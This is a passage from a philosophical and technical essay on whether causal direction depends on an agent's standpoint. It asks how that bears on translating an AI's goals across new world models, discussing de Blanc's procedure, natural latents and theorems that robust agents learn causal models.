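- An **indexical** is a word whose reference shifts with the context. At noon, "the meeting starts now" and "the meeting starts at noon" describe the same fact, but a person could believe one without the other and stay in her chair.

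Ismael thinks causation depends on us only in the pragmatic way. Ben's word "cause" plays the same part in his decisions as ours does in ours. If "cause" means whatever relation plays that part for the creature using the word, then Ann and Ben apply one concept to opposite things, as people in different towns do with "near". If it means the relation that plays that part for us, then Ben is using a familiar word for a different relation, like the people who call XYZ "water".

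She tried the case on her classes and on friends who weren't philosophers, and opinion was divided each time. This is weak evidence, but her argument doesn't depend much on the numbers. She thinks the intuitions vary because nobody has had to talk to a creature like Ben, so there is no established usage for them to reflect. Anyone who can use "near" knows that it depends on where the speaker is, but people can talk about causes all their lives without suspecting that the direction of causation depends on anything about them. They wouldn't know what to make of the headline "Creatures discovered for whom effects precede causes".

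So Ismael agrees with Price about where the concept came from and with Woodward about what makes causal claims true. If she is right, Ann and Ben don't contradict each other about the card that a machine turns over, because they are talking about two relations, each the reverse of the other. An agent that inherits a goal from Ann or Ben still has to find out which relation that person meant, but this is an ordinary question about what somebody wanted.

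### What lies beneath cause and effect

Ismael thinks the meaning of the word "cause" matters less than what the world is like, and she compares the direction of causation with simultaneity. People used the word "simultaneous" competently before physicists discovered that simultaneity depends on a frame of reference (a state of motion). A similar account of causation has to describe a deeper structure that is the same for everyone and explain what must be added to it to get causes and effects.

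For the deeper structure she turns to Pearl. On her reading of his work, the world has an invariant modal structure, which means a structure of facts about what would happen in various circumstances as well as what does happen. To ask a causal question, we choose some variables to set from outside (the exogenous ones) and let the structure determine the rest (the endogenous ones). The direction of causation comes from this choice. For the card, with 0 for black and 1 for white, the structure is just

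x₁ + x₂ = 1.

Ann makes the colour at time 1 exogenous and Ben makes the colour at time 2 exogenous, and their arrows point in opposite directions. Ben's question is as coherent as Ann's, but its answer doesn't help us decide what to do.

People normally learn what depends on their viewpoint by talking to someone with a different one. We can't do this for the direction of causation, because everyone we can talk to shares our orientation in time. Ismael says that if we all wore rose-coloured glasses, common sense would suppose that the world is red. She therefore relies on physics to describe the world's structure and on cognitive science to describe the viewpoint we share.

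The laws of the universe as a whole aren't enough to determine what an intervention would do. They determine which complete histories are possible, but an intervention would break into such a history in a way the laws don't allow. In *Causation in a Physical World*, Ismael instead takes the basic laws to be those that govern the parts of the world and how they interact. Scientists learn these laws by isolating a part in the laboratory and varying what goes into it, and the laws imply what would happen if somebody changed that part elsewhere.

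Some philosophers doubt that there is a deeper structure to find. Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, draws a parallel between causation and quantum mechanics, and suggests that an agent's access to the world is more than a partial view of something independent, because it "constitutes the relevant ontology".

*Moderate Physical Perspectivalism* (Adlam 2024) gives a reason to resist the strongest views of this kind. In a puzzle about quantum mechanics, an observer in a sealed laboratory measures a particle and sees a definite result, while an observer outside has to describe the laboratory as a superposition of all the possible results. Some physicists conclude that every fact is relative to an observer. But there would be no puzzle unless both observers' results obeyed quantum mechanics, and this fact about how their perspectives are related isn't relative to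 either observer. The same reasoning seems to apply to Ann and Ben. When we say that they view one card from opposite directions, we already assume something about that card. This supports the existence of a common base but doesn't show how much it contains.

### Whether a shared way of deliberating is enough

Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, looks for common ground in the agents themselves. Popa counts causal claims as objective if their truth doesn't vary from one agent to another, and argues that the agency theory can meet this standard:

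1. We define causation through the agent's perspective.
2. The capacities that make up this perspective are the same in all agents.
3. So we define causation through capacities that all agents share.

The capacities come from Price's model of deliberation, in which every agent divides the facts into options and fixtures. Different agents divide them differently. To deal with this, Popa describes a "detached agent", who moves from "I can bring about Y by means of X" to "X is a means of bringing about Y". The second claim still involves means and ends, which only agents have, but it doesn't mention anyone's abilities. Suppose an accountant wants to be a successful writer but can't afford to leave her job. The job is a fixture for her, yet she can see that the hours she spends on accounting affect the quality of her writing.

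Woodward describes a similar progression, which Price endorses. An agent might understand only that its own acts have regular effects. It might also understand that other agents' acts have the same effects, or that the same relationship can hold in nature when nobody acts.

The argument works well for agents who differ only in what they can reach. Someone who can't get to the water tank can still accept that filling it is a means of raising the gauge reading. The argument works less well for Ben, who has options and fixtures just as Ann does. Once he detaches himself from his abilities, he concludes that the colour at time 2 is a means to the colour at time 1. Popa supports the second premise with Price's remark that all humans share a perspective "for basic physical reasons", but the premise is about all agents, including non-human ones like Ben.

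The case of Iris and Hugo, whose different knobs led them to draw opposite arrows between two meters, is a problem even without a difference in time. Raising X is a means of raising Y with the first knob, which Iris has, but not with the second, which Hugo has. If a means only has to work with at least one knob, then X is a means to Y and Y is a means to X, so the detached agent draws arrows both ways. If we specify the knob, we are talking about particular abilities again.

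Popa gives a good reason to think that causal claims don't vary with whatever an agent happens to want or believe. But agents can deliberate in the same way and still reach different conclusions, just as people who follow the same rule for using "near" apply the word to different places.

### Colour, "here" and velocity

Other concepts also depend on the user. We can compare them by asking whether users agree, whether a rule converts one user's description into another's, and whether a description that is the same for every user underlies both.

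| | Do different users agree? | Is there a conversion rule? | Is there an invariant description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Mostly, if their eyes are alike | Not in general | Yes, how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength |
| "Here" | Only if they are in the same place | Yes, given where each of them is | Yes, the distances and directions between places |
| Velocity | Only if they are moving together | Yes, given their relative velocity | Yes, the paths of objects through spacetime |
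| Cause and effect | Mostly, among agents we know of | For some differences in standpoint | Probably, but its extent is unclear |

Two pigments can look identical to one kind of eye and different to another. So if a creature with unfamiliar eyes tells us only that both are the same colour, we can't work out how they look to us without measuring the light. "Here" is easier to translate. If someone at the tank says that the leak is here, someone 50 metres to the north can say that it is 50 metres south of here.

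Velocity has an exact rule. If an object moves at v along a line, then someone moving at u along the same line measures its velocity as

v′ = (v − u) / (1 − uv/c²),

where c is the speed of light. For cars and trains the denominator is almost exactly 1, so subtraction is enough. A train that passes a station at 30 metres per second is moving at 10 relative to a car that travels alongside it at 20. Adlam explains that physicists write the laws of relativity in terms of tensors, mathematical objects that don't belong to any frame. Combining a tensor with an observer's frame gives the numbers that this observer would measure.

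People agree about colours much more often than observers in relative motion agree about velocities, yet velocity isn't more subjective than colour. Agreement may show only that the people who agree are alike. Velocity has both a conversion rule and an invariant description, which let observers who measure different velocities work out exactly what the others will find.

### Converting causal claims

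The card passes the same two tests as velocity. More generally, when a law makes a later state x₂ a one-to-one function f of an earlier state x₁, Ann writes x₂ = f(x₁) and Ben writes x₁ = f⁻¹(x₂). We convert one description into the other by inverting the function and reversing the arrow. The invariant description is the set of pairs (x₁, x₂) that the law allows.

Noise makes the conversion harder. Suppose Ann knows that the gauge will match the tank with probability 0.9, whether somebody fills the tank or empties it. To reverse the arrow, Ben needs the probability that the tank is full when the gauge reads full. This also depends on how often the tank is full, so he can't work it out from Ann's causal claim alone. If there are two gauges, he has to add a hidden source for their readings, and it isn't clear that there is any general rule for choosing one.

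A complete rule translates Iris's knob turns into Hugo's. If Iris turns her two knobs by a and b, Hugo can produce the same change in the meters by turning his by 0.5a + b and 0.75a − 0.5b. Both accept the invariant description, which lists how each knob affects each meter.

Differences in variables are sometimes just as easy to handle. Spirtes described two particles either by their positions p and q or by the sums S = 2p + q and T = p + 2q. We can recover the positions, since p = (2S − T)/3 and q = (2T − S)/3. Raising S by 3 while holding T fixed therefore means raising p by 2 and lowering q by 1. But total cholesterol can't be translated this way, because the total doesn't determine how much of it is LDL and how much is HDL. We can work out the effect of any mixture from the effects of each kind, but we can't recover those separate effects from the total alone.

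Popa discusses a related problem for Woodward, whose definition of a direct cause refers to a set of variables that somebody has to choose. Woodward replies that adding variables may turn a direct cause into an indirect one but doesn't make the causal connection disappear. This gives a partial rule for converting a coarse model into a finer one. Henschen objects that researchers who take different possibilities seriously may choose different sets of variables, neither of which is a finer version of the other. X can then be a direct cause of Y in one set but not in the other.

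We can convert causal claims from one standpoint to another in some cases where we can say exactly how the two differ and neither leaves out information needed for the conversion. No known rule covers every difference in what agents know, control and describe.

### A weaker reading of step 1

Step 1 of the argument from perspective requires a canonical target that is the same no matter who models the world. If this means a description free of any standpoint, velocities can't be part of the target. Yet people pass on goals about velocity without difficulty. Suppose a harbour master wants a buoy to stay still relative to the quay. A captain who sails past at 5 metres per second sees the buoy move backwards at the same speed, and if she shares the harbour master's goal, she should want to see this.

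She can translate the goal because she knows the harbour master's frame. Let b be a state of the invariant base, and let D(b, f) be its description in frame f. If the old utility function U applies to descriptions in frame f₀, an agent with frame f₁ can value a new description s at

U′(s) = U(D(b, f₀)), where D(b, f₁) = s.

The agent works back from its own description to the base and then forward to the old description. Adlam describes the same two steps for switching between frames in quantum physics. The choice of f₀ isn't arbitrary, because it is the frame that the goal's author had. The agent doesn't have to adopt that frame for anything else.

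On this weaker reading, a canonical target needs only an invariant base and a rule for converting descriptions. A canonical target can then exist even if interventional structure depends on standpoint, as steps 3 and 4 claim. If Iris wants Y to respond to X, she can tell Hugo that Y should rise when somebody raises X the way her first knob does. Hugo can check this even though he would never describe that change as changing X alone.

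The method works only if the agent's new description determines everything in the base that the old goal depends on, which rules out replacing LDL and HDL with their total. The agent must also describe the old frame in terms of the base, a condition Ismael places on frames in general. A set of knobs meets this condition, but a person's intention to exercise more may not, when she could equally be said to be working less.

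Ismael points out that invariance is always relative to a range of viewpoints. The direction of causation can be part of the base if we consider only agents who share our direction in time, but it has to be part of the frame if we include Ben.

### Whether the base is too thin

A critic can accept all this and reply that the base may not contain enough to support the causal distinctions that values depend on. The more viewpoints it has to accommodate, the less it can contain. Adlam thinks that perspective-independent facts exist but are typically abstract and don't directly describe anything an observer could experience. Most goals, however, are about things observers do experience, such as tanks and gauges.

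If the base contained only joint probabilities, we couldn't tell a float gauge from a dial that controls the tank, and adding a frame wouldn't help. A base of equations might do no better, since rewriting them in an equivalent form can change what they imply about interventions. To prevent this, we need to know which equations describe separate mechanisms, but Iris and Hugo disagree about that. Including the mechanisms in the base would therefore favour one of them, while leaving them out may lose the causal arrows altogether.

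The list of what each knob does avoids this problem, because we can record the results of actions without deciding which variable each action changes. The list also distinguishes the float gauge from the dial, since filling the tank with a hose moves only one of them. The base therefore seems rich enough for a tank, but it is hard to decide which actions belong on the list. Including every physically possible action would remove the dependence on what any one agent can do, but nobody has tried most of those actions. We would have to predict their results from laws about the parts of the system, and for something like a national economy we may not know those laws or even what the parts are.

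Even a complete list would leave out some distinctions. The patient who dies for lack of antibiotics would have lived if the doctor had prescribed them, or if the distant stranger had brought them. The base contains both facts, but nothing in it makes the doctor's prescription a more serious possibility than the stranger's visit. An agent whose goal is to avoid causing deaths needs this distinction, because otherwise it would count itself as a cause of every death it could have prevented.

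We could add people's sense of what is seriously possible to the frame, but then more of the concept's content would come from the frame and less from the base. Ismael thinks concepts lie on a spectrum in this respect. Spatial concepts leave a rich invariant structure when we remove the observer's viewpoint, and causal concepts leave somewhat less. Cruelty, revenge and the value of a dollar leave very little, because they make sense only within a particular way of life. An agent could preserve every fact about what its actions do to people and still not know which of them were cruel, unless it also had a detailed description of the human life that gives the word its meaning.

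## What methods of value translation take from the agent

To translate a goal, an agent has to hold something constant while its world model changes. De Blanc's 2011 procedure holds the agent's actions and sensors constant. Natural latents hold only observed probabilities constant, so they don't involve actions. Other researchers have proved that sufficiently capable agents must learn the causal structure of their surroundings, which suggests that such agents would all share a structure to translate goals into. The argument from perspective affects these approaches differently because they make different assumptions about the agent.

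### Matching two models through the agent's actions

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each time step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left", and the world moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor symbol, such as "wall ahead", with probabilities that depend only on the new state. For each motor symbol x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states, with one column for each starting state. A matrix A contains the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

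The procedure looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. If the maps are good, we can use either model to simulate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, we can translate the starting state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's matrix for x, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to the new model's matrix T₁ˣ. Similarly, A₀φ, which gives the sensor readings that the old model predicts for each new state, should be close to A₁.

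The best maps are those that minimise the total mismatch in both directions:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The paper's formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which gives matrices of the wrong size, so this version follows the paper's prose. D compares two matrices column by column and adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences. The divergence between a true distribution p and an approximation q is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero if p and q agree and infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p.

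Once the agent has φ, the value of a new state is the average of the old states' values, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns to them. De Blanc imagines programmers defining a goal on a model they understand and having a computer translate the goal to a family of other models before they switch the agent on.

The result depends on the names of the actions but not on the names of the states. The maps depend only on how the states behave, but both sums run over the same motor symbols, so the procedure always compares "left" in one model with "left" in the other. De Blanc treats the motor and sensor alphabets as fixed properties of the agent's embodiment and doesn't consider models with different ones. The translation therefore takes the agent's actions as given. Two agents with different actions, like Iris and Hugo with their different knobs, couldn't use the procedure to pass a goal from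 one to the other until somebody had matched up their actions.

### From four cells to five

De Blanc tried the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

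A computer program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It sometimes got stuck on poor solutions, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows that map and its effect on two goals, the agent's own and one that values each old cell at the cell's number.

| New cell | Old cell that φ assigns to it | Chance of coming back to the same new cell after a round trip | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each old cell is worth its number |
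|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0.276 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.715 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.000 | 1 | 4 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc says that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true at the ends of the corridor, but a round trip returns the new middle cell to itself only 28% of the time.

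No map could match these two models perfectly. In the new model, a step left from the middle cell always leads to cell 2. Predicting the same step through the old model gives a probability of only 0.35 for cell 2 and 0.51 for the left end. The original goal survives because it concerns a place where the models match well. Suppose the goal had been to stay in the left half of the corridor. The old model doesn't determine which half the new middle cell belongs to, and the procedure gives that cell a value of one half. This is a reasonable compromise, but it comes from the averaging and not from anything in the old goal.

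The agent can see the ends of the corridor, but its actions alone would be enough to determine which end in the old model maps to which end in the new one. Suppose the agent were blind and the new model were an exact copy of the old one. If we matched each end with the opposite end, a step left in one model would correspond to a step right in the other, and the measured mismatch would be infinite.

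### Two states that look alike

Some sets of actions don't settle the translation. Suppose a lamp in a sealed cabinet is either on or off. The agent wants it on but can't see it. The agent's only actions are "flip", which switches the lamp to its other state, and "stay", which does nothing. The agent then adopts a new model with the same actions and two states, a and b.

In both models, "stay" has the matrix I, which leaves both states alone, and "flip" has the matrix F, which swaps them. The models agree perfectly if we match a with "on" and b with "off". They also agree if we match a with "off" and b with "on", because FIF = I and FFF = F. We can't tell from the sensors which matching is right, because their readings are the same in both states.

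No other map has a cost of zero. "Stay" leaves every state unchanged, so mapping from one model to the other and back must do the same, and only a one-to-one matching of states achieves that. The agent's goal therefore has two equally good but opposite translations, one in which the agent aims for a and one in which it aims for b.

Suppose the agent has a third action, "reset", which turns the lamp on whether it was on or off before. In the new model, "reset" always leads to a. If we matched a with "off", the old model would predict that "reset" leads to b, which never happens, so the cost would be infinite. The only perfect translation now matches a with "on".

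An agent with a button that always turned the lamp off would reach the same translation, because the state this button leads to would have to match "off". Agents with different abilities don't disagree here, though an agent with fewer abilities has less information to work with. This fits Menzies and Price's claim that a change in an agent's powers doesn't change the causal relations.

The procedure relies on each action keeping its old effect. Suppose an electrician rewires the reset button so that it turns the lamp off. In the agent's new model, which is accurate, state a is "on" and state b is "off", so "reset" leads to b. The procedure matches b with "on", the state that "reset" led to in the old model, and the agent will try to keep the lamp off. De Blanc lists the replacement of an agent's sensors or motors among the unsolved problems.

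Even "reset" helps only because both models already have two states. The agent's sensor readings are the same whatever it does. Interventionally minimal predictive states keep only differences that could show up in observations, so they would merge "on" and "off" into one state. De Blanc's procedure can preserve a goal that a minimal model would lose, but only if the new model happens to represent the distinction the goal depends on.

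### Translating without any actions

Wentworth and Lorell do not use actions. In their theorem, Alice can be certain that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent, meaning one that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. The theorem assumes that Bob's variable meets the mediation condition and that the two agents agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, X₁ and X₂.

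The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable makes the observations independent, so it must account for all the information they share. If Alice's variable can be determined from each observation alone, it is part of that shared information, so it can also be determined from Bob's variable. Conversely, Bob could have chosen X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₁ is fixed once we know it and is therefore independent of X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of anything Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning it must be a function of X₂.

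The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

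A scientist could use this result to construct a concept that is likely to survive a change of theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how they depend on each other, then the new theory's hidden variables determine any natural latent of those parts. But many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations share some feature that each reveals with certainty, and are otherwise independent.

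Because the definition uses only joint probabilities, it avoids the objection that causation depends on what agents can do. It also doesn't depend on a direction in time, so Ann and Ben, who remember opposite parts of history, could agree about every natural latent. The arrows in Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams describe only how a joint distribution factorises. An arrow from the temperature of a gas to one of its parts doesn't imply anything about what would happen if somebody heated the gas.

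For the same reason, natural latents don't determine which of two things drives the other, as the tank and gauge showed. Even if the gauge always agrees with the tank, so that their shared value (full or empty) is an exact natural latent, that latent is the same whether the tank drives the gauge, the gauge drives the tank, or a hidden controller sets both. An agent could therefore translate the goal that both be full, but not the goal that the gauge respond to the tank.

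Natural latents also partly depend on a standpoint, because the agents have to divide up their observations in the same way. Suppose one diary records whether it rained and whether the bus was late, and another records, for the same day, whether it rained and whether the diarist had toothache. If these three facts are independent, the rain is a natural latent of the two diaries. But if we instead put the rain and the bus in one part and the toothache in the other, the parts have nothing in common, and the only natural latent is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two parts as separate in space or time, a division that agents living in the same surroundings could probably agree on.

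A defender of natural latents could treat actions as further observations. If a coin toss decides each day whether somebody fills the tank with a hose, the toss will be correlated with the gauge reading only if the gauge responds to the tank. The joint probabilities of the toss, the level and the reading therefore distinguish the two causal graphs. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, mentions recent philosophical work by Herrmann and colleagues on this kind of reduction of interventions to probabilities over more variables. But somebody then has to choose which actions to record, and the choice will probably reflect what some agent can do.

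### Whether robust agents must learn the same causes

Different minds often arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what the words could refer to. They also note that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. If capable agents also had to agree about causes, it would be hard to maintain that causal structure is an artifact of one agent's viewpoint.

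The best support for this reply is a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). An agent's utility depends on its decision and on variables in its environment, which are connected by a causal graph. We change the environment in many ways, tell the agent about each change, and see what it decides. If it always makes the best decision, its choices alone are almost always enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its utility.

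Suppose the agent has to predict whether a plant's leaves are drooping, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. We tell it that with probability q we dried the soil and did nothing else, and that otherwise we tied the leaves upright. Let p be the probability that leaves droop after somebody dries the soil. The probability of drooping is qp, so the agent should predict drooping only when qp is more than 0.5. If it starts to predict drooping at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

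To find the corresponding probability for watered soil, with probability q we only water the soil, and otherwise we tie the leaves down. If leaves droop with probability r after watering, the probability of drooping is qr + (1 − q). An agent that stops predicting drooping at about q = 0.56 is using an r close to 0.1. Drying the soil therefore raises the probability of drooping from 0.1 to 0.8, so the agent's choices imply that dry soil makes leaves droop. An agent that had the causal direction backwards would expect drooping to be equally common in both cases, and would make mistakes that a better agent could avoid.

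According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, the general case works backwards from utility in much the same way. To keep its utility high while other things change, an agent has to know what affects its utility directly, then what affects those things, and so on.

Richens and Everitt prove that even an agent whose decisions are slightly worse than the best available must have learned an approximate causal model. This model may leave out weak causal connections, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small. The researchers also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and showed that it could recover causal models from the agents' choices.

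The original theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment variables that matter to the agent's utility, as when a forecaster's prediction doesn't change the weather. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend it to agents whose actions do affect their surroundings, such as a robot that moves around a factory and works on its products. They also identify conditions under which the behaviour of one robust agent is enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

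These results are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that agents can draw causal arrows however they like. If two agents face the same variables and the same changes but disagree about an arrow that matters to their utility, at least one of them will almost always do worse than it could have. But the theorem takes a good deal as given:

- The environment consists of a definite set of variables, which includes every common cause of any two of them.
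- A causal graph connects these variables. Richens and Everitt justify this by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that every statistical association has an underlying causal explanation.
- The agent copes with all mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention changes the value of a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by setting it to a fixed value or adding 1 to it.

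Richens and Everitt chose local interventions because we can describe them without knowing which variable causes which. By contrast, making Y depend on X in a new way would create a causal loop if Y already caused X. But we still have to know which real events count as changing X and which count as changing Y. Suppose we test agents on Iris and Hugo's box and tell them, "Somebody has raised X by 1." A successful agent must learn that X affects Y if this always means that somebody turned knob 1, but that X does not affect Y if it always means that somebody turned knob 4. We can't use the theorem to choose between these descriptions of the knobs. It shows that agents who share a set of elementary actions must agree, but step 4 of the argument from perspective concerns agents who don't share one.

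The theorem also doesn't cover a change of world model, such as replacing atoms with quantum states, because Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the set of variables. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models (2026)* warns against assuming that the right variables and mechanisms are already specified, and describes the real challenge as building world models from observations, interventions and prior knowledge.

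### What planning alone requires

An agent can do very well in an unchanging environment with less causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* shows how to extract transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts, and the agent has to bet on whether it will open at most k times in ten attempts or more than k times. The best bet is "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most k" when k is 3 or higher.

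To turn such bets into an estimate, Nayebi counts the values of k for which the agent chooses "more than k", subtracts one half, and divides by the number of attempts. Here that gives 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 attempts, the agent should choose "more than k" for the thirty values from 0 to 29, and the estimate improves to 0.295. Nayebi proves that the method still works approximately for agents that sometimes choose at random, provided they do well on average.

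*General agents contain world models* also proves that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't learn these probabilities at all. Agents need a world model to pursue goals that take several steps.

These agents must learn how each action changes the probabilities of the next state. If the state has two parts, X and Y, the transition probabilities generally don't show whether X affects Y within a single time step or Y affects X. For example, if a tank's gauge responds within seconds and the model uses one-minute steps, the whole response happens inside one step. The agent can still know what happens when it fills the tank or pushes the needle, without deciding which of these actions changed only one variable. The paper concludes that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment, and suggests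 that different abilities may form a hierarchy according to the causal knowledge they require.

Reading these results causally also assumes, as Nayebi makes explicit, that choosing an action is at least approximately an intervention. The experimenter who always sets the barometer to match the pressure violates this assumption, because her choices carry information about the weather. An agent that learned from her records would overestimate the effect of moving the needle.

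Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same family of tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memory states match one to one. This would make translation between them easy. But the result depends on the tests. A robot that sorts parcels by weight and one that sorts them by colour could both be excellent at their jobs and have no memory states in common. An agent can also succeed on a test without tracking things the test doesn't involve, such as the state of the lamp in the sealed cabinet.

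Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't settle what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, and each lights a lamp half the time. Two different mechanisms could produce these probabilities. In the first, the lamp lights when a hidden coin lands heads, whichever button the agent presses. In the second, the first button lights the lamp on heads and the second button lights it on tails. If the agent presses the first button and the lamp stays dark, the other button would have lit it only under the second mechanism.

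### Which goals depend on the agent's standpoint

We can now sort goals by how much causal structure a translation has to preserve.

| What the goal is about | Example | What the translation must preserve | What it takes from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The room stays at 20°C all year | The events and their probabilities | What it can observe, and how it divides this into parts |
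| What specified actions would do | The gauge rises when somebody fills the tank with a hose | The results of those actions | The list of actions |
| What causes what | The level in the tank is what moves the gauge | Causal arrows between variables, and sometimes what would have happened otherwise | Which actions count as changing only one thing |

A goal about what happens can be stated without causal arrows. An agent needs to know what its actions do to plan how to achieve the goal, but that knowledge isn't part of the goal itself. Iris and Hugo could both want the two meters to show the same reading, and agree on whether they had succeeded, even if they used different knobs. The argument from perspective hardly affects such goals, unless agents divide up what they observe so differently that they share no natural latent.

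Goals about specified actions need only a limited part of the interventional structure. De Blanc's procedure can preserve this part if the states record which mechanism connects the tank and the gauge, since his utility functions apply to states. The two mechanisms respond differently to the hose, so a good map will match each with its counterpart in the new model. Step 3 is true of these goals in the weak sense that somebody has to supply the list of actions. This causes no disagreement, because people who would never use the hose can still agree about what happens when somebody else does. The main risk is that the agent picks out the wrong action in its new model, as it did after the electrician rewired the button.

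The argument from perspective is mainly a problem for goals about what causes what. "X should affect Y" has one translation if knob 1 counts as changing X alone and another if knob 4 does. Agreeing on what all four knobs do doesn't settle which translation is right. If the person who set the goal had one of the knobs in mind, the goal was really about a specified action. But people often state causal goals without thinking of any particular action. For example, somebody who wants better schools to be the reason wages rise may not know which of many possible reforms would count as improving schools and nothing else.

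Many of the goals that matter most for AI systems are of this last kind. Richens and Everitt note that researchers have used causal models to define harm, intent, deception and manipulation, and that critics doubt whether anyone could obtain the models these definitions require. They reply that sufficiently capable agents will already have learned such models, and that we could extract them from the agents' behaviour. Their reply is encouraging where everyone agrees on the variables and on what counts as changing them. But some definitions of harm compare what an action did with what would have happened otherwise, and the machine with two buttons shows that knowing the effects of every action may not settle that comparison. This difficulty doesn't depend on the observer's standpoint, because nobody could tell the two versions of the machine apart by pressing buttons, whatever their other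 knowledge or abilities. To find out whether pressing the first button was a mistake, they would have to open the machine and look for the coin.
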